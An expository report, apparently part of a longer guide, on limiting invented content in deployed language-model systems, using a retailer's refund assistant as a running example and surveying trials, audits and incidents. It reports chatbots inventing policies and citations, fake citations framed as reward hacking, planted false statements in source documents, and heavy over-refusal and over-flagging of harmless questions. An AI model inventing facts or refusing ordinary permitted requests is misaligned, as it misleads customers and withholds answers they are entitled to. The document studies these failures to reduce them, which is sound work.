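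Meeting a schema is the easiest behaviour to reward, because a program can check every output with very little compute. Such training is useful where constrained decoding isn't available, but the reward measures only the format. If the refund record had no escape value for the condition of the goods, training would reward a record with an invented "unopened" but not a prose explanation that the information is missing.

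Rewarding a model for valid records alone would discourage the prose replies that kept Claude Haiku 4.5 from inventing reactions in Usman's test. A developer can avoid this by putting escape values in the training forms, removing facts from some inputs, and rewarding a record only if it is both valid and correct.

### Detailed rules or judgment

Developers also have to decide whether to train a model on many specific rules or on general values that it applies with judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI argues in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models must "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America reports in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) that the company is retiring most of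 its detailed style guidance and exploring new ways to train models on the values. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

The case for judgment is that no list of rules covers everything. A returns policy may not mention gifts, parcels left with a neighbour or a customer who was in hospital when the deadline passed. Anthropic makes the related argument that a model can handle new situations better if its training helps it understand the reasons for a rule.

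An auditor deciding whether a model broke a rule needs a standard more definite than a value. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which favours judgment in general, grants that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to identify. OpenAI made much of the case for explicit rules in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), seven months before the October revision. It says a good rule lets one reader write a reply that another would recognise as clearly allowed or forbidden, and it describes "be honest" as a good value but not a complete decision procedure. It also argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable, because people still disagree about the right trade-offs and need a text they can debate and revise.

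Guo and Wolfe's test gives some practical support for this. Their grader had the whole Model Spec, which in theory was enough to judge any reply, but they found that it graded more accurately when they added a short note on what counted as compliance in each case. If a strong model benefits from such a note when applying OpenAI's rules, a retailer's staff will probably need one too.

The October revision departs less from rules than the emphasis on values suggests. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. The new text also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Without harder examples,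 an auditor also has to guess how the values apply in those cases.

For the refund desk, the choice depends on who can check the result. The deadline, the amount and the need for a quotation should remain fixed rules, because a program can check them and an exception could release money. Judgment is more useful for recognising that a case doesn't fit the policy, which no list can fully anticipate. The prompt can leave room for it by giving the reason for the rule:

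> Refer any case that the policy does not clearly settle, even if it resembles none of the examples here. The shop's program pays approved refunds automatically, so a wrong approval costs money before anyone sees it, while a referral takes a few minutes of staff time.

The customer who was in hospital is a good test of this wording. The policy's deadline has passed, so the rule requires "deny", but the model might choose "refer" because the case is sympathetic, or approve the refund because it infers that the shop would want to be kind. If the shop wants to make exceptions for illness, it should write them into the policy, where customers, staff and auditors can find them.

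## Testing the limits together: a ten-model trial

The refund assistant now has a scope clause, a source ranking, a record with escape values, refusal conditions and a program that checks the result. Most of the evidence for these limits comes from experiments on one or two of them. Kereopa-Yorke, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Is the Contract*, tested a similar combination on ten models at Flinders University in South Australia.

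Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, motivated their work. Between 2015 and 2019 it used an unlawful calculation to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. They argue that a public body can't audit a company's model but can audit the program around it, which they call a harness.

### Three layers, four conditions

The harness's first layer reads labels attached to each question, such as its subject and risk level, and adds matching rules to the system prompt. Five rules always apply, including one against inventing dates, fees or eligibility conditions and one favoring a limited answer over a refusal. About fifteen others depend on the question. A legal question, for example, adds a ban on personal legal advice.

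The second layer limits retrieval to a registry of 951 government sources. Three models audited the registry, and the researchers used only the 741 entries that passed as the known correct sources for the test questions.

The third layer is a record with eight fields. They cover whether the question is answerable, how to route it, whether to refuse, whether to hand it to a person, whether the sources are sufficient, how to cite, whether staff should review the answer, and why. A program flags records that break the format but doesn't block or retry them. Every model followed the format more than 98% of the time.

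The ten models were Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, Phi-4 mini reasoning and Ministral 3B. They answered 146 questions about public services in 22 subjects, from court procedure to bushfire preparation. People had written 82 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the rest, and three other models rejected 47% of its drafts. Each model answered every question under four conditions, which makes 5,840 responses:

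- the model alone, with a general assistant prompt and no documents
- simple retrieval, with a prompt that asked for citations and allowed refusals
- stronger retrieval, which combined two search methods and used the same prompt
- all three layers of the harness

### What improved

The first three rows below cover all ten models. The last comes from a separate adversarial set.

| Result | Model alone | Simple retrieval | Stronger retrieval | All limits |
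|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of refusal rates, in points | 95.9 | 37.7 | 34.9 | 21.9 |
| Responses that passed the rubric | 23.3% | 62.4% | 61.9% | 78.1% |
| Responses with a citation | 0.5% | 60.5% | 60.4% | 76.8% |
| Fabricated documents | 13.45% | 6.72% | 10.08% | 3.36% |

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest refusal rates. Without documents, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.3% of the questions and GPT-5.4 mini refused 1.4%. A response passed the rubric if it earned about two thirds of the points the researchers had listed for the question.

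Simple retrieval produced most of the improvement, although Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues stress that retrieval alone didn't make the models agree. It accounted for 58 of the 74 points by which the spread narrowed and 39 of the 55 points by which rubric passes rose. The harness accounted for the other 16 or so points in each case.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 92.9% of the 56 low-risk questions when used alone and none with all the limits in place. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on the same questions fell from 53.6% to 8.9%. The paper doesn't give low-risk refusal rates for the retrieval conditions. But with simple retrieval, no model refused more than 39.7% of all questions, so retrieval and its prompt must account for at least 57 of the 81 percentage points by which Opus's overall refusal rate fell.

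Low-risk questions are only part of the picture. Sixteen of the 146 questions called for refusal, because they were unsafe to answer and not because evidence was missing. The researchers scored refusals with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × right refusals / (all refusals + 16)

Opus's score rose from 0.20 to 0.80. Working backwards from the published scores and refusal counts gives the errors behind them:

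| Model | Missed refusals of 16, alone | False refusals of 130, alone | Missed refusals, all limits | False refusals, all limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 126 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 74 | 3 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 3 | 22 | 6 | 12 |

With the limits, F1 rose for all ten models, but GPT-5.5 made three times as many false refusals and Phi-4 missed twice as many required refusals.

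The adversarial set had 30 prompts that pressed a model to produce false official material. Four models answered them, and with the limits combined, the number of responses containing a fabricated document fell from 16 of 119 to 4. Simple retrieval alone reduced it to 8, and the difference between 8 and 4 could be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did most of the judging, including of its own responses. The set measures whether models comply with requests to fabricate, whereas the refund assistant invented a shipping label in reply to an honest question.

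### What did not improve

With all the limits applied together, 76.8% of responses had a citation, but a citation checker passed an average of about 27% of the citations in them. To pass, a citation had to match a registered source, and the retrieved text had to support the claim. The average was 58.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 3.0% for Ministral 3B. Llama 3.1 8B cited sources more often than any other model, in 87% of its responses, but 6.7% of its citations passed. In 1.1% of all responses, at least one identifier matched no registered source.

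The paper doesn't compare the checker with human judgements, so some of the failures may be errors by the checker. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (Shanivendra, 2026) describes a tax-document system that used a 3-billion-parameter model, about the size of Ministral 3B, and human review found full support for 94.5% of its citations. The tasks differ, but probably not enough to explain a gap between 3% and 94.5%, so there is reason to suspect the checker.

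A bigger problem is that the Flinders checker ran only under the full harness. The paper's discussion says invented citations fell to almost zero from their level in the retrieval conditions, but no figure exists for those conditions. The trial also didn't count unsupported statements in the answers themselves, so it can't show whether the limits reduced invented content in ordinary replies.

The limits also shifted work to staff. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped refusing harmless questions but flagged 83.6% of its responses for human review, and GPT-5.5 flagged 89.0%. The prompt called for this flag on the 37 high-risk questions, but Opus also flagged about 78% of the rest. A public body that acted on every flag would save far less staff time than the refusal rates suggest.

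Of the eight subjects with enough questions to compare, housing improved least over the model alone. Its pass rate was 23% without documents, 25% to 26% with retrieval and 35% with all limits. The researchers blame the registry, which had few housing sources because much housing policy is federal.

In a small side test, the researchers planted false statements in source documents. With all limits, 2 of 12 responses repeated them as fact, compared with 1 of 12 under each kind of retrieval. These numbers are too small to rank the conditions. The researchers' explanation is plausible: their harness presents retrieved text as authoritative, much as the documents-first rule does. When they added instructions to look for signs of tampering, no response repeated a false statement as fact.

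### Answers in the prompt

For 43 questions, the harness used the benchmark's own labels for risk and for the correct response to tailor the prompt. If the correct response was a handover, the prompt explained how to fill in the handover field. If it was a refusal, a compact form of the prompt added "Refuse unsafe requests and set REFUSAL: yes". For high-risk questions, the harness added cautionary wording.

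Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues disclose this and defend it as help with the format. They point out that the models still handled handovers poorly, with F1 scores between 0.42 and 0.57, so the hints can't have determined every result. That is fair for handovers, but an instruction that appears only where refusal is correct reveals the answer, however it is worded. In live use, a classifier would have to supply the labels and would sometimes be wrong.

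The researchers therefore recalculated some results on the other 103 questions:

| Finding | On the 103 questions |
|---|---|
| Refusal rates move closer together | Survives: the spread falls from about 95 points to 18.5 |
| Opus stops refusing harmless questions | Survives unchanged, since all 56 are among the 103 |
| Models agree more on which questions to refuse | Survives against retrieval, but not against the model alone |
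| Models refuse more accurately | Untestable, since none of the 103 calls for refusal |

The agreement measure divides the number of questions that two models both refuse by the number that at least one refuses. On all 146 questions, its average rose from 0.19 for the models alone to 0.33 with the limits. On the 103, it was 0.13 alone and 0.11 with the limits. By the benchmark's labels, every refusal on these questions is false. The remaining finding is therefore a large drop in false refusals for the models that had made many. The trial provides no independent evidence that the limits help a model recognise when it should refuse.

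Even the drop in false refusals depends partly on how the researchers counted. When all the limits were applied, a program checked the refusal field. For the model alone, it searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and "not able to", so an answer that began with a caveat could count as a refusal. A model without documents may also be right to say that it can't confirm a local fee. The researchers scored that caution as an error, but they didn't count how often the models that did answer made up the fee.

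The harness had another advantage that also remains when the analysis is restricted to 103 questions. Every question came with a list of known right sources, and the harness's retrieval moved them towards the top of the results. A real search tool couldn't do this, because it has no such list. Some of the 16-point gain in rubric passes may come from this difference in the order of the results, although the researchers attribute the differences between the conditions to the prompts because all the retrieval conditions searched the same collection.

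The rules could also supply content that earned credit under the rubric. On Indigenous data governance, the pass rate rose from 17.5% with stronger retrieval to 82.5% with all limits. The harness added rules for this subject that named the relevant principles, while the researchers kept those terms out of the retrieval prompts. Without this subject, the harness's overall lead over simple retrieval falls from 15.7 to about 13.2 points.

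No condition tested one layer by itself or the harness with one layer removed, so a reader can't tell whether the rules, the registry, the record or the favoured sources produced the gains.

### Trials that change one limit

Other researchers have separated the effects, mostly in smaller studies. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a refusal instruction and a code gate, each alone and both together. The gate compares repeated answers to the same question, an answer to a reworded version, and the overlap between the answer and the document. It blocks the answer if the combined score is too low. These are the results for GPT-4o mini, with ten questions in each row:

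| Outcome | Neither | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable question, correct answer | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Conflicting sources, answered anyway | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Related text without the answer, answered anyway | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Pressure to answer, answered anyway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The gate fails on conflicting sources because the model picks one and repeats its answer consistently. Hintsanen concludes that a system needs both mechanisms, but for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, the combination scored the same as the instruction alone. The gate did make a difference for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. On 100 questions without any document, that model declined 62 with the instruction and all 100 with the gate. A retailer with a stronger model might find that the gate only adds cost.

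The evidence is stronger for code that enforces definite rules. *From Prompts to Contracts* (2026) kept the model and the scenarios fixed and changed only the enforcement. A gate built into the company's own program let no violations through, while an external filter let 30 through. The two differed in false refusals on only four scenarios, and that difference could be due to chance.

*Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) tested an assistant on 26 office tasks, adding policies in steps. The assistant completed 46.2% of the tasks with no policies, 71.8% with two and 78.2% with five. A rule describing what the assistant could do made it decline unsupported requests that it had previously tried to answer. Some of the policies address faults in the tools these tasks use, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks.

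Some limits increase fabrication when added alone. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models without giving them any documents. Among versions trained to follow instructions, asking for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74%. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also tested a prompt that asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. The share was then 45%, which suggests that most of the increase came from the request for citations rather than from length. Naboulsi's preregistered analysis gives a smaller rise, from 32% to 57%. A retailer that required citations before connecting its search tool could expect more fabricated citations too.

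*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (Zhao, Tang and Qian, 2026) also tested models without giving them documents, adding three constraints separately and then together. The study's program could confirm 38% of Claude Sonnet's references under the basic prompt. When the prompt allowed only publications from certain years, mostly recent ones, the share fell to 12%, and with all three constraints it was 11%. For GPT-4o, the shares were 24%, 2% and 0.5%. Nearly all the references still had dates in the permitted range, so checking the dates would not have flagged them. Another constraint, a request for a broad survey, raised Claude Sonnet's share to 47.5% but lowered that of the smaller Qwen 2.5 from 9% to 2%. A limit's effect on one model therefore does not reliably predict its effect on another.

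A limit can also improve one measure while barely changing another. *VeriCite* (2025) reports that removing the step that verifies citations made the citations much worse but had little effect on how often answers were correct. The step's benefit would not have shown up in a trial that measured only correctness.

### Designing a trial before release

For the refund assistant, the retailer should start with the full system and remove one limit at a time:

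| Version | Change | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | None | How many errors and referrals remain? |
| No source ranking | Remove the ranking from the prompt | Does the 45-day window return? |
| No quotation check | Accept any text in the source field | Do unsupported decisions get through? |
| No escape values | Require every field | Does the model invent a condition or a deadline? |
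| No refusal conditions | Remove them from the prompt | Which cases does it now decide wrongly? |
| Documents only | Use the open prompt with retrieval | What do all the limits add together? |
| Code only | Replace the model with fixed rules | Does the shop need a model for this? |

The last version follows *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a study of electricity control rooms. One of the study's baselines is the model without safeguards, and another is a rule-based program with them. To test the effect of removing a safeguard, the study uses tasks that should trigger it, such as malformed requests for the format check.

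Removing limits one at a time can hide the value of a limit when another catches the same error. For example, without the ranking, the model may quote the help page, but the quotation check will reject the record and send it to staff. The number of wrong refunds stays the same, so the ranking looks useless unless the shop also counts referrals to staff. Adding each limit to the documents-only version by itself would show what it does alone.

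No version should receive anything that the live system won't have. The retailer can attach the right decision and policy section to each test case for scoring, but neither the prompt nor the search tool may use them. If a classifier will choose the rules in live use, it should also choose them in the trial, with its mistakes left uncorrected. The retailer should write its prompts with one set of cases and test them on another.

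Reviewers also need to count unsupported claims the same way for every version. The simplest method is to split each reply into separate statements, including promises outside the record, and compare each one with the current policy and the order record. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced the reply. They should also identify refusals by reading the replies, so that a refusal in prose counts the same as a "refer" in the decision field.

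In some test cases, failures can be counted automatically. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant whose developers asked it about papers that don't exist, so any identifier it returned had to be invented. They also asked another set of questions twice, once with the source papers in the collection and once without. When they later added a second search index, they at first didn't remove the papers from it, which invalidated the test until they noticed. A retailer that deletes the gift rule for a test should therefore make sure that no copy remains in an FAQ.

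The cases have to be hard enough for the limits to make a difference. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), no model invented an answer in any of 5,760 responses to questions about facts missing from the text, whatever the prompt format, so such questions can't show that one prompt is safer than another. But the same models refused more questions with false premises as the text grew longer, so the shop should test with inputs as long as its real ones.

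The shop should also compare every score with that of a program that always gives the same reply. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that a system could produce results that looked perfect after its evidence check was removed, because it fell back on a default that matched the most common label. In the Flinders trial, a program that never refused would have made the right choice between answering and refusing on 130 of 146 questions, or 89%.

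Finally, measuring performance on rare cases precisely takes many test questions. GPT-4.1 mini made 13 of the 16 refusals it should have made (81%), but with so few questions the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 93%. With 160 such questions and the same rate, it would run from about 75% to 87%. If only one request in fifty calls for a referral, the retailer would need about 8,000 ordinary requests to find 160 such cases, so it is better to collect or write them separately and then weight the results by how often they occur.

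## What deployed systems show

The effect of a single limit is harder to isolate in a live system than in an experiment that keeps everything else the same, because operators often change the prompt, the model and the documents at once, and users decide what to ask. A randomised comparison, which assigns users to versions by chance, can show what a change caused. An incident report shows only that a failure can happen, while an outside audit can show how often a system fails, but usually not why. Before-and-after figures mix the effects of everything that changed in between, and an operator's own figures depend on what it chose to count.

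No published study appears to have randomly assigned live users to versions with and without these limits and then counted invented content. The nearest evidence falls short in different ways:

| System | Evidence | Who judged | Sample | Invented content | Refused or unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow generator, 2024 | Developers' test before release | Code | 157 simulated requests | 1.9% of steps, 4.2% of tables | Not reported |
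| Three legal research tools, 2024 | Outside audit | Legal experts | 202 questions | 17% to 33% of responses | 18% to 62% incomplete |
| GOV.UK Chat, 2026 | Operator's before-and-after figures | Experts and software | 1,338 questions in the latest pilot | No separate figure; 10% of answers inaccurate | 12% of in-scope questions |
| Asylum interview summaries, 2026 | Operator's spot checks | Operator's specialists | 203 summaries | No separate figure; 22% failed | Not reported |
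| Maternal-health assistant, 2026 | Live randomised comparison | Software that counted messages | About 30,000 users | Not measured | Not reported |

### Invented names and misread sources

The largest measured drop in invention comes from the workflow generator. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how the software company ServiceNow built a tool that turns a written request into a list of automatic steps in JSON. Customers can add steps of their own, so there are tens of thousands of possible names, and a model that doesn't know a customer's names may make them up. Their remedy was a search tool that suggested existing steps and database tables before the model wrote anything. These are the results for the model with 7 billion parameters:

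| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented steps | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Invented tables | 20.6% | 4.2% |
| Overlap with the right steps (0 to 1) | 0.669 | 0.672 |
| Right trigger for the workflow | 54.7% | 66.4% |

Code could detect invented steps here by checking whether each name existed in the customer's system. But the overlap with the right steps hardly changed, so the models probably replaced many invented steps with real ones that didn't belong. In one failure, the search tool didn't suggest the step that sends a Slack message, and the model used the general notification step instead. Every model tested produced valid JSON with or without suggestions, so the format alone hadn't prevented invented steps.

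A second test used 1,132 workflows from five other installations. When the researchers withheld suggestions from the model they had trained to expect them, invented tables rose from 6.6% to 42.8%, but invented steps rose only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Without suggestions, the model also used a narrower range of steps. In the largest of the five sets, it used 122 different step names, compared with 269 when it had suggestions. Across all five sets, its overlap with the correct steps fell from 0.71 to 0.63. A model can therefore have a low invention rate because it avoids anything unusual, including what the customer asked for.

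Expert users typed the 157 requests to simulate real use, so even the main test doesn't measure live use. The released product also marks any step that doesn't exist and asks the user to fix it. *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (2025) describes a later version that also suggests column names and values.

Legal research is harder to check, because a citation can be real and still not support the claim. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) audited three commercial tools that retrieve and cite documents from their owners' collections. They publicly registered their 202 questions in advance so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Legal experts scored every response by hand, and a separate reader agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48.

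They counted a response as hallucinated if it was false or wrongly claimed a source's support. An incomplete response was a refusal or an answer without a supporting source. The last column here is calculated from the others:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
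| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

Among complete answers, Ask Practical Law AI was wrong about twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Their error rates look similar across all 202 questions only because Ask Practical Law AI left more of them unanswered. It drew only on articles by the company's own lawyers, which explains why it left so many unanswered. Restricting it to those sources did little to make the answers it did give more reliable.

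LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". The links led to real documents, but the answers often misstated what those documents said. Two errors by legal research tools were failures of source ranking. Westlaw's tool reported that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI presented a rule as valid and cited the case that had overturned it.

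In many other answers, Westlaw's tool relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the answer and suppresses those to overruled cases. If so, a rule against citing overruled cases removed the citations that could have alerted readers to the bad claims, without removing the claims themselves.

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without documents. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They also wrote many of the questions to probe known weaknesses, such as recent changes in the law, though hallucination rates were high on ordinary bar-exam questions too. The products have changed since 2024, so the percentages are out of date. In the 2026 experiments with clinical guidelines, some answers still cited real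 sources that didn't support their claims.

### Public services before and after launch

GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British government services, combines most of the limits used in this field. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the system filters pages and gives more weight to document types that are current and authoritative. A router sorts each message by intent, so the system handles greetings and requests for personal advice differently from questions the guidance can answer. The model receives and returns JSON, and gives a partial answer when the guidance covers only part of a question. Separate checks examine the question before the model generates a reply and the reply afterwards.

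Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, the system's entry in the government's register of algorithms, says the prompt tells the model to ignore its training data. The search index holds about 100,000 of more than 700,000 pages, mainly because the operator removes documents likely to contain personal data.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The operator credits both its data scientists and "advances in the underlying AI models". Outsiders cannot tell how much of the 14-point gain came from each, or how much the router, the source weights and the final check each contributed.

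Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers. In the website pilot, staff scored 1,084 question-answer pairs, and in the later app pilot they reviewed answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards for published guidance, and many inaccurate answers got part of the question right. The rate of invented content is therefore probably well below 10%, but the operator doesn't publish that rate.

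In the website pilot, the system also refused some answerable questions because it couldn't confidently handle the way users phrased them. The operator added clarifying questions, and the system now answers 88% of in-scope questions. Since the launch in the government's app, more than 7,800 people have asked over 15,000 questions, and Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports the same performance as in the pilot.

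Omissions may now be the more common fault. The trade publication *AI is exposing the organisation*, from Public Sector Network, describes a reported answer that left out a threshold and any request for the facts needed to apply it. Such an answer can mislead the reader even if every sentence in it matches the guidance.

A second British system summarises interview transcripts for caseworkers at the Home Office, which decides asylum claims. In the 2024 pilot, specialists reviewed every summary before use and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The tool went to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies the model as GPT-4o and notes that the Home Office hasn't published the prompts,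 so the limits in force are unknown.

Of 203 summaries that Home Office specialists checked between April and July, 45 (22%) failed. If the sample was random, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. In a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, 30 failed, which is 15% of the original 203.

The pilot and the live checks used different criteria, however. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's rule for the live checks. A summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out important facts, but that score can't fail a summary by itself. The live test is therefore more lenient than the pilot on omissions, which makes its higher failure rate more worrying.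 But specialists may judge some summaries "not useful" that the pilot's reviewers would have passed.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the criticism that 203 checks cover only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The number checked matters far more than the percentage when estimating a failure rate, and 203 is enough to establish that the rate is high. The stronger objection is that specialists screened every summary in the pilot and now screen almost none. Caseworkers could report bad summaries to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If the tool summarised all 70,000 cases and 15% of the summaries were faulty, there were more than 10,000 faulty summaries and only seven reports.

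### A randomised trial that counted messages

*MATRI* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a WhatsApp maternal-health assistant in India that comes closest to the missing experiment. It answers urgent cases with replies written by experts and other questions from vetted guidelines. Its instructions prohibit unsupported statements and specific doses, and require the model to express uncertainty when the evidence is limited.

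From late February 2026, the platform randomly assigned new users either to this assistant or to its existing system, which sorts questions into predefined types. In the first 14 days, 21.4% of the 14,961 users with the new assistant and 20.2% of the 15,038 with the existing system sent at least one substantive message. The new assistant received 1.57 times as many messages per assigned user as the existing system.

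This is strong evidence that people wrote more. They may have found the answers useful, or they may have had to ask again. Jha and colleagues don't claim that the users learned more or became healthier. Neither group used an unrestricted model, so even counting fabricated statements wouldn't have isolated the effect of the limits.

The researchers did vary the limits in an offline test on 781 questions that real users had asked earlier. Another model scored the answers from 1 (best) to 3:

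| Version | Correctness | Completeness | Use of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 1.52 | 1.63 | 1.39 |
| No documents, urgent cases routed | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| Retrieval | 1.57 | 1.71 | 1.42 |
| Retrieval, urgent cases routed | 1.39 | 1.74 | 1.23 |

Retrieval alone didn't improve correctness. The version with both limits was the most correct and the least complete, as one would expect from experiments on refusal conditions.

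The size of the gain is hard to explain, though. Jha and colleagues report that only 17 of the 781 questions led to an expert-written reply. Even if all 17 had gone from the worst score to the best, the average would have risen by 17 × 2 / 781 = 0.04, but the table shows a gain of 0.18. Either routing affected more than those 17 questions, or something else differed between the versions. The offline test also used GPT-4 Turbo, while the live service started with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

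In a separate test with 450 messages, the system failed to escalate 31 of the 270 that needed care and escalated 24 of the 180 that didn't. The check on the finished answer triggered 160 of the 263 escalations, and the check on the question triggered the other 103. If a system can run only one check, checking the question may not be the better choice.

### What one invented policy can cost

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

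The link to the correct policy didn't protect the airline, because the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the airline's website against another. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't establish that a language model made the mistake.

In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. The company's support agent, a language model, told a customer that a new policy limited each subscription to one device, but no such policy existed. The reply spread online, and some users said they were cancelling their subscriptions before the company corrected it and apologised.

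The two cases show that the earlier estimate of 12 dollars for a wrong refund decision leaves out the rare error that becomes a legal dispute or a public complaint, which can cost far more than the refund. They don't show how common invented policies are, because nobody knows how many answers the two systems gave without incident.

### Why live figures mislead

Published hallucination rates often measure different things. Studies of medical summaries report rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The checklist also cites a review in which only two of 30 studies tested their systems on data from institutions or populations not used in development.

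Even with one definition, the mix of questions can change the rate. Suppose the refund assistant invents something in 2% of its answers about ordinary returns and 20% of its answers about unusual ones. A test set with equal numbers of both gives a rate of 11%. If nine out of ten live requests are ordinary, the live rate is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

The assistant hasn't improved, and customers with unusual cases still face the same 20% rate. The shop should therefore report the two rates separately. The mix of cases can also make a live system look worse, for example if customers bring problems that the test set didn't contain.

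Model upgrades are another source of confusion, as in the GOV.UK figures, because their effects can be mistaken for those of other changes. An operator that adds a source ranking in the same month as a new model can still separate the two effects by running saved questions through both the old and new models, each with and without the ranking. The comparison measures the ranking's effect on each model, and it takes little work if the old model is still available.

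Refusals can flatter a system even when the denominator includes only answers, because the accuracy figure then leaves out the people who got no answer. If GOV.UK Chat's two figures apply to the same questions, the share of in-scope questions that received an accurate answer is:

0.88 × 0.90 = 79%

Another 9% received an inaccurate answer and 12% received none. The operator doesn't publish the answer rate that went with the original 76%, so the improvement per question could be larger or smaller than 14 points.

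Automated judges also make errors. An early version of the judge in the maternal-health project agreed with experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked Indian guidelines as wrong. Jha and colleagues improved it by supplying the retrieved passages and asking whether they supported each claim. An operator relying on that early version would have concluded that its refusal conditions made answers worse.

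A judge can seem accurate and still be useless for measuring rare events. Suppose 2% of answers contain an invention, and the judge catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound answers:

Flagged = 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.5%

If a new limit halved the true rate to 1%, the judge would still flag 5.75%. The shop can correct for this if it knows the judge's error rates:

True rate = (share flagged − share of sound answers flagged) / (share of inventions caught − share of sound answers flagged) = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

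But if the judge might flag anywhere from 4% to 6% of sound answers, the same calculation gives results from 3.3% down to 0.7%. It is safer to have people read every flagged answer, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones to find what the judge missed.

### How many answers to check

Suppose the shop's staff audit 300 randomly chosen answers and find no inventions. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean sample would be:

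0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%

The audit found no inventions in 300 answers, which rules out rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence, but not 1% itself. At 20,000 answers a year, a rate of 1% would mean 200 inventions. For a sample without any inventions, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, or 3% for 100 answers and 0.3% for 1,000. This assumes that the auditors catch every invention. If they catch only 80%, the limit for 300 clean answers rises to 1.25%.

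Comparing two versions takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from rate p₁ to rate p₂, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, the shop needs this many answers from each version:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The number 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, split between both directions, and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a fall from 3% to 1.5%:

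n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0148) / 0.000225 ≈ 1,500

| Change in the rate of inventions | Answers needed per version |
|---|---|
| From 20% to 10% | about 200 |
| From 3% to 1.5% | about 1,500 |
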